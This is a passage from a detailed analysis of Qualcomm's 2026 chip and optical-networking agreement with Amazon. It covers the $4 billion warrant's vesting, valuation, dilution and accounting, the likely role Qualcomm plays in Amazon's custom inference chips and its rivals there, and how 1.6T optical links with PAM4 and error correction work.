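A signature or an order can be enough for shares to vest, so SentiSense's *Qualcomm gives Amazon a $4 billion warrant* is too strict in saying that they vest "only as Amazon actually buys".

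Neither TMTPost nor Sidley gives the number of shares attached to each later event. If the remaining 21.25 million shares vested evenly with payments up to $60 billion, Amazon would earn about 354 shares for every $1 million it paid, which is the rate used in the calculations below. This rate is probably a little too high, since some of the shares may depend on signatures and orders instead of payments.

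### Exercising the warrant and selling the shares

If Qualcomm's warrant uses the same cashless exercise formula as AMD's, Amazon would receive about 726,000 shares, worth $145 million, by exercising the warrant for the initial 3.75 million shares when the stock trades at $200.

Qualcomm registered up to 25 million warrant shares for resale after the announcement, according to Quartr's *Qualcomm (QCOM) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026), so that Amazon can sell them on the open market. The filing doesn't mean a sale is coming. Newsquawk's *Qualcomm (QCOM) selling stockholders may resell up to 17.8mln shares*, which covers the shares Qualcomm issued to buy the software company Modular, calls these registrations routine and notes that they create no obligation to sell.

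Quartr adds that Qualcomm receives no proceeds from the resale. This is true whenever Amazon sells to other investors, but Qualcomm would already have received the exercise price if Amazon had paid it in cash.

Sidley's team for the warrant included two antitrust lawyers, whom Qualcomm might need because exercising the warrant can trigger a notification requirement under US merger law. A company that acquires voting shares above a certain value, about $134 million in 2026, generally has to notify the authorities and wait for a set period. Receiving a warrant does not trigger the rule because a warrant has no votes. The initial 3.75 million shares alone would cost $605 million at the exercise price.

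The law exempts stakes of up to 10% that an investor holds purely as an investment. Amazon would own only about 2% of Qualcomm, but it might struggle to claim the exemption because both companies design AI chips, and the authorities have treated competitors as more than purely passive investors.

A takeover of Qualcomm could cause Amazon's warrant to vest early. When an investor bought the cargo airline ATSG in 2025, Amazon's unvested warrants in that company vested immediately. TMTPost and Sidley report no such clause for Qualcomm, nor any rule on whether Amazon may sell the warrant itself. If the terms were like ATSG's and a buyer offered $250 a share, Amazon would gain $2.22 billion regardless of how many chips it had bought.

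### What the warrant pays

The $4.03 billion that Amazon would pay to exercise the whole warrant is not the warrant's value. Amazon's gain is the difference between what the shares are worth and what it pays:

Gain = 25 million × (share price − $161.26)

If the share price is below $161.26, Amazon simply doesn't exercise, and the gain is zero.

The table shows the gain at several share prices and its size relative to $60 billion of purchases. The last two columns exclude the 3.75 million shares Amazon has already earned, because it keeps those even if it buys nothing more.

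| Share price | Gain on all 25 million shares | Share of $60 billion | Gain on the 21.25 million unvested at issue | Share of $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $161.26 or less | None | 0% | None | 0% |
| $200 | $0.97 billion | 1.6% | $0.82 billion | 1.4% |
| $250 | $2.22 billion | 3.7% | $1.89 billion | 3.1% |
| $300 | $3.47 billion | 5.8% | $2.95 billion | 4.9% |
| $400 | $5.97 billion | 9.9% | $5.07 billion | 8.5% |

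Qualcomm's shares would have to reach about $401, two and a half times the exercise price, for the warrant to be worth as much as a 10% discount on $60 billion of purchases.

### Why ten years to run adds value

The warrant is worth a good deal even at a share price of $161.26, where the table shows no gain. If the shares were equally likely to trade at $61.26 or $261.26 in ten years, their average price would equal the exercise price. Amazon would gain $100 a share at the higher price and lose nothing at the lower one, so the right to buy one share would be worth $50 on average, before discounting for the ten-year wait.

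A warrant is worth more when the share price could vary more widely, and Qualcomm's shares move a lot. Qualcomm reports a market value of $134.0 billion for the shares held by outsiders on 27 March 2026, or roughly $127 each. In the next quarter, it spent $1.4 billion buying back 8 million shares, at an average of about $175. In March, the share price would have had to rise $34 before a warrant with this exercise price was worth exercising, but within three months such a warrant could have been well in profit.

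The Black–Scholes formula, which Credo used for its own warrant to Amazon, turns this into a figure. In the version for shares that pay dividends, the value of the right to buy one share is:

Value = S × e^(−qT) × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

Here S is the share price, K the exercise price, T the number of years left, r the interest rate and q the dividend as a fraction of the share price. N is the normal distribution, which converts d₁ and d₂ into probabilities:

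d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r − q + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

The symbol σ stands for volatility. Roughly, the first half of the formula is the present value of the shares Amazon can expect to receive, and the second half is the present value of what it can expect to pay for them.

Dividends lower the warrant's value because Amazon does not receive them until it owns the shares. Qualcomm pays $0.92 a share each quarter, or $3.68 a year, which is 2.3% of the exercise price (Qualcomm, 2026). On 25 million shares, that comes to $92 million a year.

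The next table assumes a share price equal to the exercise price, an interest rate of 4% and ten years to run.

| Volatility | Value per share | Value of 25 million shares | Share of $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $54 | $1.35 billion | 2.2% |
| 35% | $60 | $1.51 billion | 2.5% |
| 40% | $66 | $1.66 billion | 2.8% |

Without the dividends, the figure at 40% volatility would be $2.3 billion instead of $1.66 billion. The formula also assumes that Amazon waits until the last day to exercise the warrant. Amazon may exercise vested shares earlier, for example to collect dividends, which adds a little to the value.

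All these figures assume that every share vests, so they are closer to a maximum than a forecast. If Amazon stopped after $20 billion of purchases, it would have earned about 10.8 million shares, assuming they vested at an even rate. At $60 each, the rights to those shares would have been worth about $650 million on the day of issue.

### Dilution

Qualcomm had about 1,050 million shares in late July, so 25 million new shares would increase the total by 2.4%. By 2 November 2026 the total had risen to 1,070 million, probably largely because of the Modular shares, which would make the increase 2.3%.

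This overstates the cost to other shareholders, because Amazon would pay for the shares or else take fewer of them. US accounting rules therefore use the treasury stock method to calculate earnings per share. It assumes that the company spends the exercise money on buying back its own shares at the market price, and it counts only the shares left over:

Net new shares = 25 million × (share price − $161.26) / share price

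| Share price | Bought back with the exercise money | Net new shares | Increase on 1,070 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 20.2 million | 4.8 million | 0.45% |
| $250 | 16.1 million | 8.9 million | 0.83% |
| $300 | 13.4 million | 11.6 million | 1.08% |

The formula is the same for a cashless exercise, so the dilution is the same however Amazon exercises, provided Qualcomm uses any cash it receives to buy back shares.

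The warrant will affect reported earnings per share even less for some years, because the calculation leaves out shares whose conditions Amazon has not met. At $200, the initial 3.75 million shares add only 0.7 million to the diluted share count. By comparison, employee awards and similar instruments added 12 million in the June quarter, when Qualcomm reported 1,057 million basic shares and 1,069 million diluted shares.

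Buybacks are also on a larger scale. Qualcomm bought back 19 million shares for $2.8 billion in the March quarter, according to its *FY2026 2nd Quarter Earnings Release* (2026). At that pace, it could offset the entire warrant in four months, but with cash it could otherwise pay out or invest.

### How Qualcomm accounts for the warrant

US accounting rules treat shares or warrants that a supplier gives to a customer as a reduction in the selling price, unless the customer provides some separate product or service in return. Qualcomm therefore has to record the cost as contra-revenue, in these steps:

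1. It estimates the warrant's fair value per share on the day of issue, using a method such as Black–Scholes.
2. It estimates how many shares Amazon is likely to earn.
3. It spreads the resulting cost over the sales to which those shares relate.
4. As it recognizes each sale, it deducts that sale's portion of the cost from revenue.

If Qualcomm values the warrant at $60 a share and Amazon buys $1 billion of chips, Amazon would earn about 354,000 shares at the even rate, worth $21 million. Qualcomm would receive $1 billion in cash but report $979 million of revenue. If the chips cost $650 million to make, gross profit would fall from $350 million to $329 million, and gross margin from 35% to 33.6%. The initial 3.75 million shares would reduce revenue from early sales somewhat further.

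As long as Qualcomm classifies the warrant as equity, it updates the number of shares it expects Amazon to earn but keeps using the value per share from the day of issue, even if the share price changes. At a share price of $300, Amazon's gain on those 354,000 shares would be $49 million, more than twice the $21 million deduction. If the share price stayed below $161.26 until 2036, Amazon would gain nothing from holding the warrant to the end, but Qualcomm would still have deducted the $21 million.

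The $60 billion figure refers to Amazon's payments. Even if Amazon made all of them, Qualcomm would report somewhat less revenue because it records the warrant's value as contra-revenue. The reduction would be about $1.5 billion if Qualcomm valued the warrant at $60 a share.

### The $120 million gap

Qualcomm's revenue in the September 2026 quarter was $10.322 billion under US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its adjusted revenue, which excludes items the company considers unrepresentative, was $10.442 billion according to ケータイ Watch's *クアルコム、2026年度第4四半期および通期決算を発表* (2026), $120 million more than the GAAP figure.

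The warrant is a plausible cause of the difference. Qualcomm issued it in that quarter, and GAAP and adjusted revenue had been identical in the June quarter, at $9.947 billion. The difference is also in the expected direction, because contra-revenue lowers GAAP revenue and a company may choose to add it back in its adjusted figures.

The amount is much harder to explain this way. At $60 a share and with even vesting, contra-revenue is about 2.1% of sales, so a $120 million deduction would require $5.6 billion of sales to Amazon in one quarter. Qualcomm's chief financial officer had said that revenue from Amazon would start only in the following quarter.

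Qualcomm could instead have deducted the cost of the initial 3.75 million shares without waiting for the sales, as companies sometimes do with advance payments to customers. But those shares would be worth $200 million to $250 million at the values in the table above. To get $120 million, Qualcomm would have to value them at $32 each, which implies volatility of only about 14% a year over the full ten years. At 40% volatility, it would have to assume that Amazon exercises after about a year and a half.

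GAAP and adjusted revenue can also differ for other reasons. For fiscal 2025, a year before the warrant existed, Quartr lists GAAP revenue of $44.3 billion and adjusted revenue of $44.1 billion, so the gap ran in the opposite direction. The warrant may account for part of the $120 million difference, but the timing of sales and the size of the initial grant suggest that it doesn't account for all of it.

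### How Amazon records its side

Under US accounting rules, a customer generally treats something of value it receives from a supplier as a reduction in the price of what it buys. If Amazon buys $1 billion of chips and values the rights it newly earns at $21 million, it records the chips at a cost of $979 million. Amazon depreciates data-center equipment over several years, so the saving would reach AWS's profits gradually.

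Amazon then holds an asset whose value changes with Qualcomm's share price. It already carries warrants in other companies at fair value among its "other assets" and reports changes in that value outside operating income. Qualcomm's accounts keep the warrant at its value on the day of issue, so if the shares rose sharply, Amazon would report a gain, but Qualcomm would report no matching loss.

Even a gain of $2.22 billion would be small for Amazon. Spread over ten years, it would average $222 million a year, about 0.1% of the capital spending Amazon planned for 2026.

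### How strongly the warrant binds Amazon

If Amazon gave its next $1 million of business to another supplier, it would forgo the right to buy about 354 Qualcomm shares. The right to buy each share is worth $54 to $66, so Amazon would lose $19,000 to $24,000, or roughly 2% of the purchase. Supporters of the agreement argue that the warrant ties Amazon to Qualcomm, and this loss is a measure of how strong that tie is.

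For a customer of Amazon's size, 2% is a modest volume discount. Credo valued its warrant to Amazon at 9.5% of the purchases needed for full vesting. A rival custom-chip supplier with a gross margin of 35% could match Qualcomm's offer by giving up about 6% of its gross profit. Differences between chips can be far larger than 2%. Amazon advertised its Trainium2 servers as offering 30–40% better price-performance than its GPU servers. A 2% advantage might decide between nearly equal bids, but it would not make up for a late or slow chip.

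Unlike an ordinary discount, the incentive also changes with Qualcomm's share price. At $300 a share, the shares Amazon had yet to earn would be worth almost 5% of the purchases. If the price fell to $100, the chance of a later recovery would still give them some value, but much less than at the start. Amazon's incentive to buy would therefore be weakest when Qualcomm was in trouble and most needed the orders.

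The incentive also weakens as the warrant nears expiry. If the share price were still $161.26 in September 2034, the right to buy one share, with two years left, would be worth about $36 at 40% volatility, compared with $66 when Qualcomm issued the warrant. The reward for further purchases would then have fallen to about 1.3%, just as Amazon was choosing the later generations of chips on which most of the $60 billion depends.

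If the shares vest in large steps, the incentive could be much stronger as Amazon nears the end of each one. For example, if there were ten equal steps, each of 2.125 million shares for $6 billion of payments, and the share price were $250, completing a step would earn Amazon $189 million. If Amazon were $500 million short, that reward would equal 38% of the remaining purchases, and it would have good reason to bring forward an order. But just after completing a step, it would have to spend another $6 billion before earning anything more. Marvell avoided most of this effect in its warrant to Google by dividing almost all of the shares into 240 small portions.

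Amazon has similar incentives to buy elsewhere. It holds a warrant to buy Marvell shares at $87.77, which vests as Amazon makes purchases from Marvell until January 2030. Marvell shares traded at about $234 in August 2026. At that price, Amazon would gain about $146 on each vested share, slightly more than it would gain on a Qualcomm share at $300.

Design work probably ties Amazon to Qualcomm more firmly than the warrant does. Once a chip is in production, moving it to another supplier would mean repeating much of the layout, packaging and testing, with months of delay. Switching is easier when Amazon plans the next generation of chips, because much of that work has to start again whichever supplier it chooses.

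## What Qualcomm may be making: the custom inference chips

How hard it would be for Amazon to leave Qualcomm depends on how much of each chip Qualcomm designs. Neither company had named a chip by early December 2026, so outsiders had to infer Qualcomm's role from the timetable, the profit margins and a few remarks by its executives.

Qualcomm may be turning Amazon's own designs into finished chips by handling layout, foundry orders, packaging and testing. It may be supplying circuit blocks for a chip whose architecture belongs to Amazon, or chiplets, small dies combined in one package. Or it may be adapting one of its own accelerators to Amazon's specification. Futurum thinks the announcement fits either an Amazon architecture or a Qualcomm one, and says the two "price very differently" for Qualcomm.

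| | Production services | Circuit blocks and chiplets | Adapted Qualcomm accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Amazon pays for | Engineering work and finished chips | Licenses, or chiplets by the unit | Complete accelerators |
| Usual gross margin | About 20%, more if the work includes design | Above 90% for licenses, less for chiplets | 50% or more |
| Who controls the architecture | Amazon | Amazon | Mostly Qualcomm |

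The margins are rough guides from comparable businesses. Alchip, which mainly lays out and delivers other companies' chips, had margins of around 20% in 2023 and 2024. Arm, which licenses designs, has margins of more than 90%. Among companies that sell their own accelerators, AMD's margins are about 50% and Nvidia's are more than 70%. One project can combine several of these roles.

### The timetable

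Qualcomm's custom chips were much further along in development than its HBC memory technology throughout 2026. The table draws on Qualcomm's April results, the Investor Day transcript from Qualcomm (2026), LSEG's transcript of the July call and Palkhiwala's September remarks in Fierce Network. The entries before September refer to unnamed hyperscaler customers of Qualcomm.

| Date | Custom chips | HBC |
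|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | First shipments on track for later in the year | Design not yet complete |
| June 2026 | Two hyperscaler contracts won in about six months | Launch planned for mid-2027 |
| July 2026 | Orders received and wafers started | First design sent for manufacture |
| September 2026 | In production for Amazon | |
| December quarter 2026 | First revenue expected | |
| Mid-2027 | | Launch of the AI250 expected |

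A large AI chip usually takes two years or more to get from architecture to volume production. Tony Pialis, the Alphawave founder who now runs Qualcomm's data-center business, told investors in June 2026 that Qualcomm had won both contracts in his first six months there. By the end of July, the company had started making wafers, so engineers must have begun the designs before Qualcomm won the contracts. They could have worked at Amazon, Alphawave or Qualcomm itself, which had been talking to a hyperscaler since at least July 2025.

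Amon said Qualcomm sometimes orders production wafers as soon as TSMC has finished the masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, without waiting to test samples. That could save several months at the end of a project, but it would not shorten the architecture and logic design that come first.

### Evidence that Amazon controls the design

Pialis described Qualcomm's custom work as taking customers' specifications and helping them build their chips. Qualcomm may write the RTL or convert a customer's existing design into chiplets. It then works on yield (the share of usable dies on a wafer) and manages production. Qualcomm's *Engineering the next era of purpose-built silicon* advertises "flexible engagement models", which let customers choose how much of the work to hand over.

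Converting a design into chiplets can be valuable because large dies fail more often. In the simplest model, the share of dies without a defect is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, only 45% of dies measuring 8 square centimeters would be free of defects. Four dies of 2 square centimeters provide the same area, but 82% of those would be good, and the manufacturer discards only the bad ones. A complete working set would then use 9.8 square centimeters of wafer instead of 17.8. The real saving is smaller, because designers put spare circuits on large dies and because chiplets need extra links and more complicated packaging.

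Amazon would keep control of the architecture in an arrangement like this. It says it designs its chips "in lockstep with the teams building frontier AI models", and it would have little reason to give up that advantage. SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* describes Amazon as working with several custom-chip partners and avoiding commitment to any single design. Qualcomm could become another of those partners without changing how Amazon works.

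The phrase "multi-product manufacturing" comes from Fierce Network's summary of Palkhiwala's remarks, so it is weaker evidence than a direct quotation. But the warrant counts payments for manufacturing services toward vesting, and Palkhiwala did list "high-performance, low-power, high-yield manufacturing" among the things Qualcomm brings to custom chips. He also mentioned Qualcomm's computing and connectivity technology, so the company probably does more than arrange production.

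Qualcomm may have got the work through Alphawave's connectivity technology. Amon said in June that Alphawave had been licensing circuit designs to customers and that many of the custom-chip projects contained them. He said talks sped up once Qualcomm owned Alphawave because Qualcomm had more manufacturing capacity and a bigger supply chain. He did not name the customers. If Amazon was among them, it may already have been developing a chip with Alphawave's SerDes or die-to-die links when it gave Qualcomm the production work. That would explain how a contract from the first half of 2026 could lead to wafers by July.

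Licensing alone could not bring in the $1 billion or more that Qualcomm expects from each of its two custom-chip customers in fiscal 2027. At an assumed license fee of $100 per chip, a customer would have to make 10 million chips in a year to pay Qualcomm $1 billion. If Qualcomm sold sets of chiplets at $500 each, the customer would have to buy two million sets. If it sold finished chips at $4,000 each, the customer would have to buy 250,000.

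The margin also suggests that Qualcomm is supplying finished chips. In June Palkhiwala expected it to be "slightly below" Qualcomm's overall gross margin, but his July guidance implied a margin between 30% and 40%, far below that of a licensing business.

A supplier can end up with a margin like this by buying memory for its customer. Suppose Qualcomm spends $2,000 on each chip, excluding memory, and charges $4,000, a gross margin of 50%. If it also buys $2,000 of memory for each chip and passes it on at cost, its gross profit is still $2,000, but its margin falls to 33%. If the price of memory then doubles, the margin falls to 25%.

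Amon said in June that Qualcomm had secured the wafers and memory needed for the $5 billion of data-center revenue it expects in fiscal 2027, most of it from custom chips. This doesn't prove that Qualcomm buys memory for Amazon, since accelerators such as the AI200 also need memory.

### The case for a Qualcomm accelerator

Some accounts treat the chips as Qualcomm's own accelerators. Lilly refers to "Qualcomm's custom AI accelerators", and NAND Research's *Qualcomm & AWS Ink Multi-Generation Deal for Custom AI Silicon* states as fact that the chip uses HBC. NAND Research gives no source for this claim, which doesn't fit its own dates, since it expects revenue from Amazon's custom chips in the December quarter of 2026 but the first HBC product in mid-2027. It also describes HBC as working silicon, although Qualcomm had not yet demonstrated it.

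Qualcomm separates HBC accelerators from custom chips. On the July call, Amon listed the accelerators among the company's "merchant platforms". Qualcomm's September announcement does not mention HBC, although the company presents it elsewhere as its main technical advantage. This omission is weak evidence that the deal does not involve HBC, because Amazon may have wanted to keep the details secret.

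A version of the AI200 would fit the timing better. That card does not need HBC, and Qualcomm planned to deploy it in 2026, so a version for Amazon could have been in production by September. AWS had also used Qualcomm's earlier accelerator in its DL2q servers. But a margin in the 30s would be low for an accelerator that Qualcomm designed at its own expense. Amazon is a large enough buyer to demand a low price, so the margin doesn't rule out an AI200, but an Amazon design is more likely.

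The French publication LeMagIT's *Puces IA : contre toute attente, AWS se fournira chez Qualcomm* (2026) says the agreement casts doubt on the future of Inferentia, which had not advanced for two years. Amazon could replace Inferentia with an inference-only chip from Qualcomm. But Amazon had already moved much of its inference to Trainium, and Inferentia's decline doesn't show who designed the new chip.

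Some of the chips may not be accelerators. In its announcement, Qualcomm refers to custom silicon for AI data centers and says the companies are "working together on AI inference". That description could also cover a chip that connects accelerators or manages their memory. Marvell's agreement with Google, for example, covers network and storage controllers as well as inference chips.

The most likely first product is therefore an Amazon design that contains some of Alphawave's circuits and that Qualcomm delivers as a finished part.

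### Where HBC could come in later

The timing makes HBC less likely in the first product, but not in later generations. If Amazon tested HBC in the first half of 2027 and then spent two years developing a chip that used it, production would start in 2029, with about seven years left on the warrant.

Amazon could use HBC without giving up its own architecture. Pialis said that one device can hold several HBC stacks in standard packaging. Such a device would not need a silicon interposer, the expensive layer that connects HBM to a processor. Qualcomm already plans to offer HBC as an attachment to its C1000 processor. Amazon could in principle place the same stacks beside a Trainium die and use them for decode, which it plans to give to Cerebras's machines.

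Qualcomm could probably charge more for such a component than for production work, because Amazon could not buy it elsewhere. Amazon might hesitate for the same reason, as it prefers several suppliers for each component. It would also have to adapt its software to divide each model between Trainium's circuits and those in the HBC stacks.

Futurum suggests watching whether AWS deploys HBC accelerators or rents out Qualcomm-branded servers, as it did with the Cloud AI 100. Outsiders might learn less from a chip that Amazon sold under its own brand, as it does with Trainium.

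### Qualcomm's rivals in custom chips

Broadcom is by far the largest supplier. INDmoney's *Why Broadcom and Marvell Are The Real Winners Of The AI*, an investor article that cites Broadcom's filings and earnings call, says Broadcom shipped $10.8 billion of AI chips in one quarter of 2026. That is more than twice what Qualcomm expects from its whole data-center business in fiscal 2027. According to NAND Research, Broadcom's customers include Google, for its TPU, and Meta, for its MTIA chips. INDmoney puts Broadcom's gross margin at about 77%, but that figure covers the whole company, including software, rather than custom chips alone.

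Marvell is Qualcomm's most direct rival at Amazon. INDmoney describes it as a co-designer of Trainium, Inferentia and Microsoft's Maia accelerator. MediaTek, which also comes from the phone business, is a second design partner for Google's TPU. If Amazon wants only layout and production from Qualcomm, it can compare Qualcomm's price with Alchip's.

Qualcomm's strongest argument against these companies is its manufacturing volume. Amon said it uses more than a million wafers a year on the most advanced processes. It also sends more than 75 designs a year for manufacture, over 30 of them with advanced transistors, and can increase production on a new process to 100,000 wafers within about two quarters. A supplier with this much business has more influence over foundries when capacity is short. In the quarter INDmoney describes, Broadcom's AI orders were almost three times its shipments, so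 some customers may be looking for another supplier.

Amazon's needs would be small by comparison. If each of its chips contained two 8-square-centimeter dies and each wafer yielded 30 good dies, Qualcomm would need about 17,000 wafers to make 250,000 chips, less than 2% of its annual wafer volume on advanced processes.

Despite that volume, Qualcomm was short of capacity for Apple's modems in 2026, and buying wafers for phones gives it no priority for HBM or the advanced packaging that large AI chips need.

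Amon also cited consistency. Intel can sell its slower processors as cheaper models, but a phone maker needs every unit of a chip to perform alike, so Qualcomm designs its chips to a narrow specification. He said customers had told Qualcomm about failures and rework in data-center parts, and that Qualcomm could do better. Its experience with phone chips applies only partly, because they are much smaller than data-center chips. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about 90% of dies measuring 1 square centimeter would be good, compared with 45% of the large ones.

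Qualcomm's low-power design experience should be useful to Amazon, which wants more computing from each megawatt. That experience would matter most if Qualcomm designed the computing circuits. If Amazon designs them, Qualcomm can still save some power through the layout and the links between dies, but Amazon will already have made many of the decisions that determine how much power the chip uses.

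Amazon gains a second supplier of custom chips and connectivity more than a new kind of service, because Marvell's 2024 agreement with AWS already covers both. That agreement contradicts NAND Research's claim that none of Marvell, Broadcom or MediaTek offers both to one hyperscaler in a single deal. NAND Research considers the combination Qualcomm's strongest advantage.

### The conflict of interest

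The main objection to using Qualcomm is that it also sells accelerators that compete with its customers' chips. Futurum, which raised the objection, says the tension grows with every hyperscaler Qualcomm signs.

The risk to Amazon depends on Qualcomm's role. If Qualcomm lays out the whole chip, its engineers would need all of the chip's logic, and Qualcomm would also learn from the orders how quickly Amazon plans to expand. If it only supplies circuit blocks, it would learn much less. If it adapts its own accelerator, it would learn what Amazon's models need and could use that knowledge in products for other cloud companies. Microsoft, one of AWS's main competitors, plans to use HBC in its data centers.

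Amazon could also lose out in a wafer shortage. If Qualcomm earned higher margins on its own accelerators than on custom chips, it would have a financial reason to use the scarce wafers for its accelerators first.

Qualcomm's best reply is that custom-chip customers benefit from the technology it develops for its own products. Pialis told investors that suppliers win custom work through their portfolios of circuit designs, and he offered customers both HBC and Qualcomm's computing circuits. Broadcom and Marvell avoid the conflict, but they have no accelerator business of their own to help pay for such technology.

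Large technology companies often buy from their competitors. Samsung designs its own phone processors, but Amon said on the July call that Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips were in about 70% of Samsung's flagship phones. AWS rents out Nvidia's GPUs alongside Trainium, and Amazon's planned sales of Trainium will put it in more direct competition with Qualcomm.

These examples only partly answer the objection, because a company that buys a finished chip does not have to show the seller its own designs. For a custom chip, Amazon would need contract terms that reserve manufacturing capacity and keep Qualcomm's custom-chip engineers separate from its accelerator teams. Amazon could also lay out the most sensitive circuits itself and give Qualcomm only the finished blocks to place on the chip.

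## Optical links in the agreement

Amazon has less reason to worry about what a supplier might learn from the optical part of the agreement. Optical links follow industry standards, so Amazon can use parts from different makers at the two ends of a fiber without showing any of them how its AI chips work. Qualcomm said in its announcement that the links would support connections within Amazon's data center networks.

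### Why AI data centers use so much fiber

AI chips need fast connections to exchange intermediate results, as well as KV caches when prefill and decode run on separate machines. Copper is best for the shortest connections because it is cheap and needs no laser, but it loses more signal at higher data rates and over longer distances. At the speeds used in a 1.6T link, a thin copper pair loses roughly 8 decibels per meter, which leaves about a fortieth of the power after two meters. Glass fiber loses about 0.35 decibels per kilometer, so 96% of the light remains after 500 meters.

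An ordinary copper cable works over about a meter at these speeds, enough to connect machines in the same rack. Cables with signal-processing chips in their plugs, which Credo and Marvell sell, reach a few meters. Operators use fiber for anything longer. Each increase in speed shortens copper's reach, so a connection that used copper in one generation may need fiber in the next. At Qualcomm's Investor Day in June, its data-center chief, Tony Pialis, said that the need for connectivity doubles every two years along with AI computing, and that optics are replacing copper cables.

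The number of links also grows quickly with the size of the network. The usual design is a "fat tree", which SiliconANGLE's *AWS details new RNG data center network design* (2026) describes as having edge switches next to the servers, core switches at the top, and a third set between them. If every switch has k ports, a fat tree can connect k³/4 machines at full speed using 5k²/4 switches. With 64 ports per switch, that is 65,536 machines and 5,120 switches.

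Such a network needs two links between switches for every machine, or 131,072 in total. If all these links use fiber, with an optical module at each end, the operator has to buy 262,144 modules. That is four per machine, not counting modules for any fiber between the machines and the edge switches.

### From one chip to another

An optical module is a plug about the size of a finger that fits into the front of a switch or server. It contains lasers, modulators, light detectors and usually a DSP. A bit passes through a link between two switches in these steps:

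1. The sending switch adds check data to a block of bits. Its SerDes combines many slow parallel streams into eight fast serial ones.
2. The signal crosses several centimeters of circuit board to the module. The board weakens high frequencies more than low ones, which blurs the signal.
3. The module's DSP measures the blurred voltage, determines which value the switch sent, and produces a clean copy.
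4. A laser shines steadily into a modulator, which varies the brightness of the light to match the DSP's signal.
5. The light travels through the fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so it covers 500 meters in 2.5 microseconds.
6. A detector turns the light into a weak electric current, and an amplifier strengthens it.
7. The DSP in the receiving module removes the distortion added along the way and passes a clean signal to the receiving switch.
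8. The switch's SerDes splits the fast streams into slower parallel ones, and the switch uses the check data to correct any remaining errors.

The DSP prepares the electrical signal, and the laser and modulator turn it into light. *Qualcomm inks AI chip, optical networking deal with Amazon* (Deutscher, 2026) instead describes the DSP as the chip that does the conversion. Qualcomm's announcement mentioned no lasers or modulators, so the company may not be selling those parts to Amazon.

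### Four levels of light and eight lanes

In the simplest optical link, the light is either bright or dim, and each pulse carries one bit. Faster links use four-level pulse amplitude modulation (PAM4), in which each pulse has one of four brightness levels and carries two bits.

| Brightness | Bits |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 00 |
| Low | 01 |
| High | 11 |
| Highest | 10 |

Neighboring levels differ by one bit, so if the receiver mistakes a level for the one next to it, which is by far the most common error, it gets one bit wrong instead of two.

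PAM4 doubles the data rate without more pulses per second. However, the gap between neighboring levels is only a third as wide as with two levels, which lets much weaker noise cause an error. This is the main reason fast modules need a DSP.

A 1.6T link has eight lanes, each carrying 200 gigabits of data per second. The lanes may have separate fibers or use different colors of light in the same fiber. The figures for one lane and for the whole link are:

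| | One lane | Eight lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 200 gigabits per second | 1,600 gigabits per second |
| With encoding and check data (6.25% more) | 212.5 gigabits per second | 1,700 gigabits per second |
| Pulses, at two bits each | 106.25 billion per second | 850 billion per second |

Each pulse lasts 9.4 trillionths of a second, during which light moves less than two millimeters along the fiber. Qualcomm describes its circuits for this generation as 224-gigabit, the name of a speed class somewhat above the 212.5 gigabits per second a lane needs.

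The check data allow forward error correction, in which the receiver repairs errors without needing the data to be sent again. Ethernet, the most common networking standard, adds 300 check bits to every 5,140 bits of data. Together they form a block of 544 ten-bit groups, and the receiver can repair up to 15 damaged groups per block.

If the receiver misread one bit in 10,000, a 1.6T link would make 170 million errors per second, but an average block would contain only about half an error. If the errors were scattered at random, the link would produce an uncorrectable block less than once in fifty years. At one misread bit in 4,000, it would produce one about every half hour. A small loss of signal quality can therefore make a reliable link unreliable. Real errors also tend to come in bursts, so the DSP has to keep the error rate well below the limit.

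### The power a link uses

Engineers compare links by the energy they use per bit, which is the module's power divided by its data rate. For a 1.6T module that draws 25 watts, an assumed but realistic figure, this is:

25 watts / 1.6 trillion bits per second = 15.6 picojoules per bit

The DSP typically uses roughly half of a module's power, or about 8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit here. The lasers, modulators and amplifiers use most of the rest. Qualcomm gave no power figure for its optical DSPs when it announced the agreement.

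The two modules on a link draw 50 watts in total and can carry data both ways at full speed, for a combined 3.2 terabits per second. Moving a bit from one end to the other therefore also takes 15.6 picojoules, as long as the link is busy in both directions.

Sending the 42.9-gigabyte KV cache from the earlier example would use only about 5 joules, as much as a 25-watt module draws in a fifth of a second. But modules use almost as much power when they have little to send as when they are busy, and a large network contains many of them. The 262,144 modules in the fat-tree example would draw 6.6 megawatts continuously. A DSP that used 20% less power would save about 0.65 megawatts of that, which Amazon could use to run more AI chips.

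### What Qualcomm gained from Alphawave

Qualcomm's experience was mainly in wireless communication. It obtained its SerDes and optical DSP technology by buying Alphawave Semi. NAND Research and CircleID both put the price at about $2.4 billion. Pialis and others founded Alphawave in Toronto in 2017. The company first licensed SerDes designs to other chipmakers, and in 2022 it bought Banias Labs, an Israeli developer of optical DSPs. By the time Qualcomm bought it, Alphawave was selling licenses, custom chips and its own connectivity chips.

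Qualcomm was one of Alphawave's customers, and Pialis told investors he had worked with Qualcomm for years as a supplier before joining it. He didn't name the hyperscalers that used Alphawave's products. He said he had been talking for two years about getting the connectivity chips into production, and that in 2026 a first major hyperscaler had qualified them (tested and approved them for use).

In June Pialis described three generations of connectivity products. The speeds in the last column assume eight lanes.

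| Generation | Status or plan in June 2026 | Speed of a link |
|---|---|---|
| 800-gigabit DSPs | In production | 800 gigabits per second |
| 224-gigabit lanes | In production by the end of 2026 | 1.6 terabits per second |
| 448-gigabit lanes | 2028 | 3.2 terabits per second |

The 1.6T links for Amazon probably use the middle generation. On that schedule, Qualcomm was about to start producing the chips when it announced the agreement, although it could already supply Amazon with 800-gigabit parts. The companies also said they were working on "future-generation solutions", which fits the plan for 2028.

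Alphawave had also developed "coherent-lite" products. Coherent links carry data in the timing of light waves as well as their strength, and the receiver needs its own laser to read the data. They reach farther than PAM4 links but require more complex chips. Coherent-lite is a simpler version for links of up to a few tens of kilometers. According to Deutscher, Qualcomm's most advanced optical DSP, the CO400, reaches up to 12 miles and is suitable for connecting separate data centers. Amazon might buy such chips too, but the links in the announcement are inside its data center networks.

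### Chips or whole modules

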